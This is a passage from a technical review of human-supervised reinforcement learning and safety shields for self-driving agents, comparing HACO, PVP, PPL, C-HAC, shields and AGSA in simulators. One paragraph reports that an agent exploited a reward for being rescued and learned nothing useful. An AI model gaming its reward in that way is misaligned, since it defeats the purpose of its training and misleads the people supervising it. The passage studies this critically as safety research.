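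The success rate halved when the person took over less often and drove for longer each time. The agent receives one cost per takeover, so 8,300 steps of human driving produce 83 costs in ten-second stretches and 830 in one-second stretches. Short stretches also show the agent more of its own mistakes and less ordinary driving. HACO therefore works best with a supervisor who intervenes often and briefly, which is probably more tiring. Some of these experiments ran only once, so the 40% is a rough figure, though the two complete failures are unlikely to be due to chance.

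### The test in CARLA

In CARLA, the agent also had to train its image-processing network from scratch. HACO trained for 8,000 steps, which took about ten minutes with a person supervising, while PPO trained for 500,000. Both had a 35% success rate in the unfamiliar town, but HACO committed 11.84 violations per drive and PPO committed 80.84.

The reduction in training is impressive, and in this test the HACO agent also drove more safely afterwards. But both agents failed on about two drives in three, and HACO still averaged nearly 12 violations per drive, which is poor. PPO was also a weak baseline, since it had done worse than SAC in MetaDrive and the CARLA test did not include SAC. The short training in one town may explain part of the low success rate, as *HAIM-DRL* suggests for its own CARLA agents.

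### Why the agent drives slowly

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are limited by driving more cautiously than those trained with a reward. The agents drive slowly and often yield at intersections. This is because a supervisor who sees trouble coming usually brakes first, so braking is common in the takeover data and gets a higher proxy value than the action the agent chose. Supervisors also have fewer chances to show when it is safe to speed up, because a car that is driving well at a good speed needs no takeover.

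In a sample drive from *HAIM-DRL*, a HACO agent stopped three times and sometimes braked very hard, while the agent trained with the extended method stopped once, to yield at a roundabout. Unnecessary stops and hard braking barely affect success rate or return as long as the car arrives in time, but on a real road they would force the drivers behind to brake too.

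## PVP and the methods built on it

Like HACO, proxy value propagation (PVP) learns a value from takeovers without a reward, but it keeps that value on a fixed scale. Peng and colleagues first presented it at NeurIPS 2023 as a small change to existing algorithms that learn action values. Two methods from 2025 build on it. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) applies each takeover to the states the agent was about to enter. Confidence-guided human-AI collaboration (C-HAC) lets the agent keep learning after the person leaves.

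### Labels of +1 and −1

As in HACO, each step of a takeover gives two actions, the person's $a_h$ and the agent's rejected $a_n$. PVP stores both in a human buffer and keeps the agent's own driving in a separate one. The critic learns to value the person's action at 1 and the rejected action at −1 by minimising

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2.$$

These labels cover only the states in which the person drove. To reach the others, PVP adds a temporal-difference (TD) loss, which is the Bellman error with the reward left out, and applies it to every recorded step:

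$$\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')\big)^2,$$

where $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.

The +1 spreads backwards to earlier actions, as value does in HACO. If the critic values braking behind a broken-down truck at 1, the target for the action one step earlier is 0.99. The target for the action fifty steps (five seconds) before the braking is $0.99^{50}\approx0.6$.

The −1 does not spread in this way, because the target uses the best action available in the next state. Driving up to the truck leads to a state where braking is worth 1, so the critic values the approach at 0.99, even if the approach made the takeover necessary. PVP does not penalize steps for causing a takeover, whereas EIL would mark them as bad and HACO would assign them part of the takeover's cost.

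The fixed scale limits the harm. Multiplying out the two squares gives

$$Q(s,a_n)^2+Q(s,a_h)^2+2+2\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big).$$

The last part is the term from conservative Q-learning (CQL) that HACO uses, and PVP adds the squared terms. In HACO, each step of human driving in effect adds 0.5 to the value, which can build up towards $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$ over a long stretch. In PVP, the value stays just below 1 however long the person drives.

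### Why the labels are not rewards

Peng and colleagues explain why a simpler approach fails. It would give a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each rejected one, and then run a standard algorithm. The Bellman update needs the state that followed an action, so a reward has to belong to an action that the car executed. The car never executed the rejected action, so there is no next state from which to calculate a target, and the −1 is never used.

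With only the +1 left, a rescue of 50 steps earns about 39.5 points after discounting, while an agent that never needs rescuing earns nothing. In a preliminary experiment, the agent exploited this, much as EGPO's agent could exploit its guardian, and learned nothing useful no matter how much the person helped.

This is an argument against rewarding human driving. It does not apply to RLIF, which penalises the start of a takeover.

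### A steadier agent and balanced batches

HACO's agent chose its actions partly at random, which supervisors found tiring. PVP instead builds on TD3, whose policy gives a single action for each state. When Peng and colleagues replaced TD3's policy with SAC's stochastic one in CARLA, the success rate fell from 73% to 20%, and the supervisor drove for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600.

PVP also draws half of every training batch from the human buffer and half from the agent's, whereas HACO drew uniformly from a single buffer. At the 37% takeover rate of the main MetaDrive run, uniform sampling would put about 37 human steps in a batch of 100, compared with PVP's 50. The difference is larger late in training, when takeovers become rare.

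### Results in three simulators

In the main MetaDrive experiment people supervised with a keyboard for 40,000 steps, or a little over an hour.

| Method | Total steps | Human steps | Training violations | Test violations per drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 76.8 | 0.90 | 85.7% |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 40,000 | 12,800 | 30 | 0.77 | 75.5% |
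| PVP without the TD loss | 40,500 | 13,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 22% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 1.46 | 46.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 4.5% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | – | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | – | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |

The TD loss matters most, because without it the agent has labels only for the states in which someone took over, and it reaches its destination on only 22% of drives. PVP also beats the other takeover methods by a wide margin (HACO reached 14% here). Its results against ordinary reinforcement learning are more mixed. PVP had far fewer training violations than TD3, the algorithm it modifies, and its agent reached the destination more often, but that agent had nearly twice as many violations per test drive as TD3's. PVP's lead over SAC in success rate is well within the variation between SAC's runs.

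The number of training violations depends heavily on the control device. PVP had 12 with a steering wheel, when the person drove for 26% of the steps, and 21 with a gamepad, when the person drove for 19%. The success rate was 81% with the wheel and 92% with the gamepad. Test violations rose with both devices, to 1.54 per drive with the wheel and 1.31 with the gamepad. Peng and colleagues noticed that people tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limits. HACO can assign ever higher values to such extreme actions, which may be why it did worst with the gamepad. PVP's bounded values seem to prevent this.

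In CARLA, PVP reached 73% success after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for IWR and 47% for HG-DAgger. PPO and TD3 never completed a route after a million steps. Peng and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version of PVP in CARLA | Human steps | Route completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6,600 | 92% | 73% |
| With the simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 79% | 47% |
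| Without balanced batches | 2,800 | 62% | 33% |
| Without the agent's own steps | 4,200 | 71% | 33% |
| CQL term instead of the squared labels | 8,000 | 62% | 27% |
| Random policy | 12,300 | 40% | 20% |

Only the complete version has a standard deviation, so the others were probably single runs. The amount of human driving also varied more than fourfold. The agent without balanced batches had less than half as much human driving to learn from, which may explain part of its poor result. Still, every change made the agent worse, and most of the drops were probably too large to be due to chance.

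Adding the reward lowered the success rate in both simulators. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward does not match what people want from a driver. Another possible cause is a conflict with the fixed scale of the labels, since a reward of about one point per metre soon pushes values far above 1.

The third driving test took place in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The agent trained on two scenes with medium traffic and was tested on a third. PVP needed 20,000 steps and 16 minutes, while TD3 needed 300,000 steps for a similar result. The person was in control for only 1,200 steps, or 40 seconds at the game's 30 steps a second. With only one test scene, it is hard to say how well the agent's skill generalizes.

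### What the supervisors reported

Few studies of takeover methods survey the supervisors about their experience. Peng and colleagues gave a questionnaire to five students, all of whom had driving licences and had played video games. Each had to complete at least ten successful practice drives before the main experiments. They supervised the methods in random order and rated each from 1 to 5. On the stress question, a higher score means less stress.

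| Question | PVP | IWR | HACO | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent do what you intend? | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Does it learn fast and drive well? | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| How relaxed was the training? | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

HACO's low score on the last question fits the complaints about random, jittery agents. PVP's lead over IWR on that question is negligible with five people, so the study is better evidence for smooth agents in general than for PVP. The paper also doesn't mention hiding from the students which method was new.

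No session lasted more than an hour, and the students rested for at least three hours between experiments. The ratings therefore measure the strain of a short session with an agent that performs poorly, not whether attention fades over a working day or when the agent is so good that the supervisor has almost nothing to do.

### PPL: applying a takeover to the road ahead

When a person takes over early, the agent never reaches the dangerous states that the person foresaw, so the human buffer contains no examples of what to do there. PVP spreads values back to the steps before a takeover, but it provides no labels for the states that would have come next. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), two of whom had also worked on PVP, try to fill that gap in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*.

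Once a second, PPL predicts where the car would go if the agent held its current action for ten steps, and draws the path on the human supervisor's screen. If the path leads into another car or off the road, the supervisor takes over for the next ten steps. At each of these steps, PPL also predicts the $L$ states that the agent's action $a_n$ would have led to. It then assumes that the supervisor would prefer the human action $a_h$ to $a_n$ in the current state and in all $L$ predicted states. With $L=4$, each step of the takeover yields five preferences, so a one-second takeover yields 50.

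The policy learns from these pairs directly, without a critic. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\pi(a_h|\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n|\tilde s)\Big),$$

where $\tilde s$ is the current or predicted state, $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta=0.1$. If the policy considers the person's action a tenth as likely as its own, the loss is about 0.81. It falls to 0.69 when the two are equally likely and to 0.58 when the person's action is ten times as likely. An ordinary behaviour-cloning loss on the human steps keeps the policy close to what people did.

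The assumption gets weaker the further ahead it reaches. If a car is drifting towards a barrier, a gentle turn may still be right 0.4 seconds later, but after two seconds only hard braking might help. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that describes this trade-off. The gap between the person's return and the agent's is of the order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits, and a longer horizon $L$ reduces it. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how wrong the assumed preferences are, and a longer horizon increases it. In MetaDrive the best value was $L=4$, and performance declined with longer horizons.

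The MetaDrive experiments used real people and a policy trained for 20 million steps as supervisors. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, except that PPL needed only 6,000 when the trained policy supervised it. One competing method, ThriftyDAgger, has the agent request help in novel or risky states.

| Method | Human steps | Success rate (person supervising) | Expert steps | Success rate (trained policy supervising) |
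|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 1,200 | 80% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% | 2,500 | 56% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% | 2,900 | 49% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% | 2,700 | 33% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% | 3,900 | 11% |

The results with the trained policy are more informative because that policy applied the same takeover rule to every method, based on the same predicted paths. PPL's lead there must therefore come from how it learns. Removing the preference loss cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, which supports this. Training on the preferences alone gave 4%, so the method also needs the cloning loss. These runs were short, so PVP's 46% after 10,000 steps is consistent with its 86% after 40,000. They show that PPL learns faster, but not that it produces a better driver in the end.

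The results provide even less information about safety. The main results tables don't include safety violations in training or testing, and in MetaDrive's safety environment a car can collide and still reach its destination. A graph of one human-supervised run shows the safety cost falling during training, but there is no comparison with the other methods.

For the main results, PPL used the simulator itself to predict the car's path, which would not be possible in a real car. Cai and colleagues therefore tried a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary, and the success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. This model is still limited as a safety aid because it ignores the movement of other cars, which cover ten metres in one second at 36 km/h. Another limit is that the supervisor approves a path predicted from one action, whereas the agent chooses a new action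 at every step.

Cai and colleagues present the display as a way to reduce the supervisor's mental effort, but they did not measure effort. The claim is plausible because the person no longer has to guess what the agent is about to do, though judging a new path every second also takes effort.

### C-HAC: learning on after the person leaves

PVP's agent learns to drive like its supervisor, caution included, and it performed worse when a reward was added during training. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate learning from a person and learning from a reward into two stages. A person supervises the first 50,000 steps, and the agent then trains alone with a reward for another 950,000. This also shortens human oversight, which *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) identifies as a heavy demand on operators and an obstacle to large-scale use.

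The human-guided stage uses a version of PVP in which the critic outputs a normal distribution of possible returns instead of a single value. Training pulls the distribution for the person's action towards 1 and the one for the rejected action towards −1. Meanwhile, a second critic learns from the simulator's real reward how well the human-guided policy drives, but does not yet affect the driving. The stage ends once a minimum number of steps has passed, the average spread of the second critic's distributions has fallen below a threshold, and the policy meets a condition on its action probabilities.

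C-HAC then copies the human-guided policy. The original stays fixed, and the copy trains to maximise the reward. At every step, the second critic estimates a mean return and a standard deviation for the action each policy would take, $Q_g,\sigma_g$ for the original and $Q_r,\sigma_r$ for the copy. The confidence that the copy's action is better is

$$P=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_g-Q_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}}\right),$$

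where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The copy drives only if $P$ exceeds 0.85. Suppose its action has an expected return of 105 and the original's has 100. If both standard deviations are 5, $P$ is 0.76 and the original drives. If both are 3, $P$ is 0.88 and the copy drives.

The safeguard depends on the critic's accuracy. The standard deviations measure how much returns vary rather than how uncertain the critic's estimates are, so the critic can still produce a narrow distribution for a situation on which it has almost no data.

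Li and colleagues also give a theorem that the mixture of the two policies does at least about as well as the human-guided policy, but the formula cannot be right. With their threshold, it guarantees an improvement proportional to $\sigma_{\max}$, an upper limit on the standard deviations. Any larger number is also a valid upper limit, so the guaranteed improvement could be arbitrarily large.

The experiments are more convincing. Training used 20 MetaDrive scenarios, and people supervised with a steering wheel.

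| Method | Total steps | Training violations | Test violations per drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-HAC | 1,000,000 | 176 | 0.16 | 91% |
| C-HAC's human-guided stage only | 50,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| PVP | 50,000 | 36 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Distributional SAC, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |

The three takeover methods each used about 15,000 steps of human driving. Further training without a supervisor raised C-HAC's success rate by eight points and halved its test violations, but caused about 140 more violations during training. This stage had roughly a fifth as many violations per step as the supervised stage, but it still required a setting where crashes were acceptable. The same algorithm trained with no supervisor at any stage had 42 times as many training violations as C-HAC and produced a worse driver.

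PVP's figure of 0.90 test violations per drive is less certain. The figure and its standard deviation match those in PVP's own paper to the third decimal, but the success rates differ. Li and colleagues may have copied the figure, in which case the large improvement in the human-guided stage comes from comparing different experiments. PVP's random version failed in CARLA, but C-HAC's human-guided stage also used a random policy and did well, so that failure may not apply to other algorithms and tasks.

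Without the switch between policies, performance fell by 70% when the agent began to train on the reward. A switch that compared only the mean returns reduced the fall to 50%, and one that used the full confidence test reduced it to 20%. In one congested scene, the human-guided policy slowed down and waited, while the C-HAC agent accelerated and overtook.

### Late and careless supervisors

Peng and colleagues assume that the supervisor is attentive throughout training and always demonstrates the desired action. PVP gives every human action the same value, +1, so a panicked swerve counts as much as a smooth correction. The paper refers readers to an appendix for evidence that poor demonstrations damage learning, but the appendix contains no such experiment. Instead, it derives an upper limit of $\kappa+\varepsilon\psi$ undesirable actions per step during training. At the keyboard run's takeover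 rate of 0.37, a person who gets 1% of their own actions wrong could add up to 0.0037 undesirable actions per step, or 148 over 40,000 steps. The formula does not cover what the agent learns from those actions. Peng and colleagues suggest adding a cost signal that penalises bad demonstrations. PPL relies on the same assumption about the supervisor.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 11,162 takeovers by drivers on real roads in three Chinese cities. Most involved navigation or lane changes, and 22% involved avoiding obstacles. Drivers often reacted late or took over when the car's plan was fine. The researchers therefore generated alternatives to each recorded path, including variations on the car's plans and the driver's correction started 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A network trained on good driving and on the takeovers scored the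 alternatives, and the driving model learned from one only if it scored clearly better than the recorded path.

They tested the models in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model that imitated the takeovers directly in 75.3%, and the model with corrected takeovers in 81.6%. Imperfect takeovers were therefore useful even when copied directly, but correcting them first more than doubled the improvement. Timing explains only part of this gain, since success was 73.2% when the researchers kept the earlier corrections but dropped the random variations on the car's plans. In these tests, the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths and could not react to the car.

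Too little human driving can also hurt performance, although most of these papers count reducing it as progress. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) describes a method that clones takeovers as they happen and predicts when a person would take over. It reports that limiting the human to 1,500 frames hurt performance badly and could leave the agent worse than the model it was meant to improve. The suggested reason is that so little data leads to wrong predictions about when to hand over control.

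*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE (self-aware guided exploration), in which the agent's software requests a takeover instead of relying on the supervisor's vigilance. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state and the chance of a safety violation. SAGE combines that chance with the networks' uncertainty into a risk score and hands over control when the score passes a threshold. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been poor, so the handover happens sooner.

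SAGE also accounts for bad advice by weighting each expert action by $e^{\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_n)}$. An expert action that the critic rates one point below the agent's gets a weight of 0.37, and one rated a point above gets 2.7. Hug-DRL would give the lower-rated action a weight of zero.

Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on traffic scenes from Waymo's recorded data, altered to make other cars behave more dangerously. On scenes not used in training, the SAGE agent crashed in 13% of drives and the SAC agent in 44%. But SAC trained without a supervisor, and the comparison included no other takeover method. The supervisors in these driving tests were trained policies that could respond at once. A person who has stopped watching the road would need time to understand the situation before taking the wheel.

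## Shields, safety filters and fallback controllers

The distance rules that performed poorly as EGPO's switch were based only on how close the car was to something. A program acting as a shield can also check whether the car could still avoid a crash after the proposed action, so it can step in while there is time.

### Formal shields

To build a formal shield, researchers write a model of the environment and a safety rule, and a program uses them to compute which actions to allow in each state. The model specifies what can happen after each action and needs only the features that matter for safety, such as positions and speeds. The safety rule marks some states as unsafe, such as those in which two cars overlap. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work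 since.

The strictest kind of shield assumes that other road users may always make the worst possible move. The program starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. A state is dangerous if, whatever the agent does, some move by the others can lead to an unsafe state or to one already marked as dangerous. When the program finds no more dangerous states, the remaining ones form the safe set $W$, and the shield allows

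$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a : s'\in W \text{ for every state } s' \text{ that can follow } s \text{ and } a\}.$$

Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because the program would otherwise have marked it as dangerous. A car that starts in $W$ therefore stays there, whatever the agent chooses. This guarantee holds during and after training and, unlike the bounds for EGPO and HACO, does not depend on a supervisor's error rate.

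A shield can filter actions before or after the agent chooses. If it filters beforehand, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from, which some versions of PPO accept. If it filters afterwards, it checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe, as EGPO's guardian does with a learned policy. Filtering afterwards is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns. If the agent proposes a swerve and the shield brakes instead, an algorithm that credits the result to the swerve will learn that swerving is harmless. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the result to the action that the shield chose.

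Assuming the worst about other drivers is often impractical, since an oncoming car could always cross the centre line. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the car could afterwards keep the probability of an unsafe state within the next $h$ steps at or below a limit $\varepsilon$. The limit applies separately at each step, so the risks can add up. If an overtaking manoeuvre has a 4% risk of a crash and the limit is 5%, the shield allows it every time. Over 20 independent manoeuvres, the chance of at least one crash is $1-0.96^{20}$, or 56%.

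A shield that allows some risk can help an agent learn. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone on a grid where wind could push it off course. With a shield that limited risk to 3% or 5%, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with one that allowed no risk.

### A braking example

A simple shield for following another car needs only a few lines of arithmetic. This one comes from a master's thesis by Zoon (2021), *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $d$ the gap to the car ahead, $a$ the proposed acceleration and $T$ the length of a time step. The shield predicts

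$$v'=v+aT,\qquad d'=d-T\left(v+\frac{aT}{2}\right).$$

To be cautious, it assumes that the car ahead stops dead. With $b$ as the maximum deceleration, the car then needs $v'^2/2b$ metres to stop. The shield allows the action only if

$$\frac{v'^2}{2b}+10<d'.$$

The 10 metres are a buffer that also has to cover the lengths of the cars. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with $T=1.5$ seconds and $b=8$ m/s².

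| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after the step (m/s) | Distance covered in the step (m) | Stopping distance afterwards (m) | Gap needed, with buffer (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 19.5 | 25.9 | 23.8 | 59.6 |
| 0 | 15 | 22.5 | 14.1 | 46.6 |
| −2 | 12 | 20.3 | 9.0 | 39.3 |
| −8 | 3 | 13.5 | 0.6 | 24.1 |

With a gap of 60 metres, the agent may accelerate at 3 m/s². At 50 metres, the inequality limits $a$ to about +0.85 m/s², and at 40 metres to −1.8 m/s², so the agent has to brake. Below 24.1 metres, even full braking fails the test, so the shield needs a fallback, which here would also be full braking.

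The shield checks only one step ahead, but its protection extends beyond that step because any action it allows leaves more room than the stopping distance plus the buffer. Full braking will therefore pass the test at the next step too.

The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. Suppose the road is covered in snow and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². With a 40-metre gap, the shield still allows a deceleration of 2 m/s². After that step the car is travelling at 12 m/s with less than 20 metres left, but it needs 24 metres to stop.

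Delay has a similar effect. If the car ahead is stationary and the measured gap is half a second old, a true gap of 40 metres appears as 47.5. The shield then lets the agent hold its speed when it should make the agent brake. In this case the buffer prevents a crash, but only about 3.4 of its 10 metres remain.

The rule also does not account for a car that cuts in from the next lane, which can shorten the gap faster than any braking by the car ahead. A shield also cannot protect against objects the car's sensors miss. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a car out of states marked as collisions, but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. More detailed models would cover more situations, but the computation grows with the number of states. Current methods can handle billions of states, which may still be too few for real traffic.

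### Shields in CARLA

Zoon tested the braking shield in CARLA with an agent that ranks a short list of possible actions. The shield goes down the list and executes the first action that passes. In one scenario, the agent had to drive along a straight, empty road. Any steering would have taken it off the road, so the shield blocked all steering. In the other, the agent shared a single lane with about ten vehicles and controlled only the pedals.

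The thesis also introduces a shield built around a cautious driving policy. For the traffic scenario, that policy is the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car:

$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right],\qquad d^*=d_0+\tau v+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $d^*$ the desired gap, $d_0$ the minimum gap, $\tau$ the desired time gap and $\Delta v$ the speed difference between the two cars. With Zoon's settings of $d_0=30$ metres and $\tau=4$ seconds, the desired gap is 70 metres when both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. In critical situations the agent may not accelerate harder than the formula prescribes. As the gap grows, the shield lets the agent exceed that acceleration by a larger margin, until every action is allowed.

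No collisions occurred during training with either shield. Zoon repeated the training five times for each scenario, with 200 or 1,000 episodes per run. An unshielded agent would have crashed within a few hundred metres at best. When later tested in traffic without a shield, the agents trained with shields still had no collisions and averaged 6.0 m/s, while the agent trained without one averaged 0.2 collisions per kilometre and 5.5 m/s.

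These are good results on easy tasks. The shields received exact positions and speeds from the simulator and had an accurate model of how the car would respond to each pedal setting. Each trained agent drove 100 test episodes of at most 30 seconds. At 6 m/s, the five runs together covered at most 90 km, so the tests could easily have missed a rare failure.

The shield in *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) does not need the current positions of other road users. If an observation is old, the shield calculates every position the other car could have reached since, and allows only actions that are safe for all of them. For example, suppose the last observation is 1.5 seconds old and showed a car moving at 10 m/s. If that car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², it has travelled between 12.75 and 17.25 metres since then.

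He tested such shields in CARLA at an uncontrolled intersection and at a pedestrian crossing, with delays of up to 1.5 seconds. The driver was CARLA's autopilot, modified to be reckless, so the tests show how well the shields protect a bad driver but not how they affect learning. The shields prevented every collision. With longer delays, they intervened earlier and for longer, and the time needed to compute the intersection shield rose from 1.5 to 167 seconds.

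The model divided distances into 2-metre steps, and rounding errors occasionally put the car in a state for which the shield had no safe action. None of these cases led to a violation, but the formal guarantee did not cover them. Delay also made the shields more restrictive. In a separate grid game, a robot had to collect treasures without bumping into a child. With a shield that filtered actions beforehand, the robot's average score fell from 50 to 30 as the delay rose from zero to three steps.

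The same thesis describes a probabilistic shield for a learned controller that follows a planned path through a car park. The shield runs in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator, and does a separate calculation for each nearby pedestrian. It allows an action if the action's chance of avoiding a collision is at least $\lambda$ times the best chance available. This rule always allows at least one action for any one pedestrian, but it permits considerable risk when even the best action is dangerous. If the best action has a 60% chance of avoiding a collision and $\lambda=0.95$, the shield also allows an action with a 57% chance. With two pedestrians, there may be no action that is allowed for both, although this did not happen in the tests.

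Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an ordinary automatic emergency brake over 20 random scenes. The brake was active 19% of the time on its own and 8% of the time when the shield was added. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 1.00 m/s³ with the brake alone and 0.65 m/s³ with the shield alone. The variation between scenes was about as large as these averages, so the gain in comfort is uncertain, but it makes sense that a system that steps in earlier can brake more gently.

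### A filter for human drivers

Replacing a human driver's action outright can unsettle the driver, and in a race it may make them lose time or control. The human-centred safety filter in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) changes the driver's action as little as possible. Like a formal shield, it checks whether the car could still avoid a crash later, but it learns this check from experience in the simulator instead of computing it from a model.

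The filter starts from a safety margin $g(s)$, the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. The margin is negative once the car has left the track or hit another car. The filter's safety value is the smallest margin that will occur if the car takes action $a$ now and then drives as safely as possible:

$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

If the car is 4 metres from the edge but will come within 1 metre of it in the next bend even with the best driving, the value is 1. A negative value means the car can no longer stay on the track. This $Q$ differs from the usual action-value function, which adds up rewards.

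Let $V(s)$ be the value of the safest action. The filter executes the action $a$ that solves

$$\min_a\ \|a-a_h\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,a)\ge\gamma V(s),$$

where $a_h$ is what the driver did. Here $\gamma$ is 0.7 and limits how fast the value may fall. If $V$ is 2, the action must have a value of at least 1.4. The value can thus shrink by at most 30% per step and approaches zero without becoming negative, provided that the estimates are right.

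They were not accurate enough for the filter to search all possible actions, so it considers only mixtures of the driver's action and the action of a separately trained safe policy. Training took over three weeks and 12.8 million steps, and the car was often put in dangerous situations on purpose. The filter has no formal guarantee and was trained with one car on one circuit.

Oh and colleagues tested the new filter with 83 people in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes in one of three groups, and then for another five minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 drove with the new filter, 29 with a conventional filter that took full control at the last moment, and 25 without any filter. Participants knew only that they might receive assistance.

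The new filter almost eliminated failures, and drivers using it left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The difference in collisions between these groups was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in safety between the two filters. The filters differed more clearly in how they intervened. The new one was active for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the conventional one, but its corrections were much smaller on average (0.184 against 0.305, combining steering, throttle and brake). Drivers also reported feeling more in control and more satisfied with the new filter than with the conventional one.

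Frequent small corrections may therefore bother people less than rare large ones. They might also help a learning agent, because a small correction keeps the executed action closer to the one the agent selected.

### When the human supervisor is fallible

Programs can also back up a human supervisor. PE-RLHF (physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback), from Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, pairs the person with a traffic model of the same general kind as the intelligent driver model. A set of value networks scores the person's action and the model's, and the car executes the one with the higher score:

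$$a=\begin{cases}a_h & \text{if } \hat Q(s,a_h)\ge\hat Q(s,a_{\text{model}}),\\ a_{\text{model}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a tired supervisor accelerates towards a queue, for instance, the traffic model would brake and should score higher than the supervisor. As in HACO and PVP, the agent learns a proxy value from the person's driving, without a reward. The method is also designed to minimise interventions.

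Huang and colleagues assume that people drive well in most situations but sometimes make mistakes through distraction, fatigue or lack of skill. They argue that the learned policy will do at least as well as the traffic model even when human guidance deteriorates. This requires sufficiently accurate value estimates, because the car will execute a bad human action if the networks rate it above a better one from the traffic model. The guarantee is also only as good as the traffic model. Matching a model that only follows cars and changes lanes would help little when a pedestrian steps into the road. Huang and colleagues report better safety and efficiency than competing methods across several driving scenarios, including with human guidance of varying quality.

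Xue, An and Yan's *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* presents agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), which addresses a different weakness, the need for constant human attention. A second learning program, the gating agent, decides when to hand control to the person. Other methods request help when the agent is uncertain or when people would probably have taken over. In a MetaDrive example, the uncertainty-based method did not request help at a dangerous moment, when the car was pointing the wrong way. The method that imitated people's takeovers requested help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

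AGSA instead asks the person for two judgements. When the gating agent requests a takeover, the person says whether it was worthwhile. After driving for a fixed number of steps, they say whether this stretch went better than their previous one. A reward model learns from these comparisons. If it scores the new stretch at 2 and the previous one at 1, it predicts that the person will prefer the new one with probability

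$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1}\approx0.73.$$

The gating agent's reward combines the person's judgment of the request with the reward model's score for the driving that follows. The agent learns the long-term value of handing over control and of not doing so, then chooses the option with the higher value.

The driving agent gets a reward of −1 for the step before each handover and 0 for its other steps. It does not learn from the person's steering, so it cannot pick up bad habits directly from clumsy human driving. However, a parked car would also earn 0, the highest possible return, so the gating agent has to learn to request help when the car is stuck as well as when it is in danger.

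Xue and colleagues thus assume that people can judge driving reliably even if they drive badly. This is plausible when people compare two short drives, because they have time to think. The method is weakest when the gating agent misses a danger. The agent then sends no request, so the person has nothing to evaluate. Because the method does not require the person to watch, there may be nobody ready to prevent a crash.

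They prove that the combined driving of agent and person earns at least as much as the better of the two would alone, minus

$$\frac{2\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error of the reward model in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of only 0.01, this subtracts 200 points. A car that earns at most one point per step cannot collect more than 100 points after discounting, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The experimental evidence is more useful. In MetaDrive and on simulated walking robots, Xue and colleagues found that AGSA trained more safely and produced better policies than earlier takeover methods, including with inexperienced people.

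### Driving without the shield

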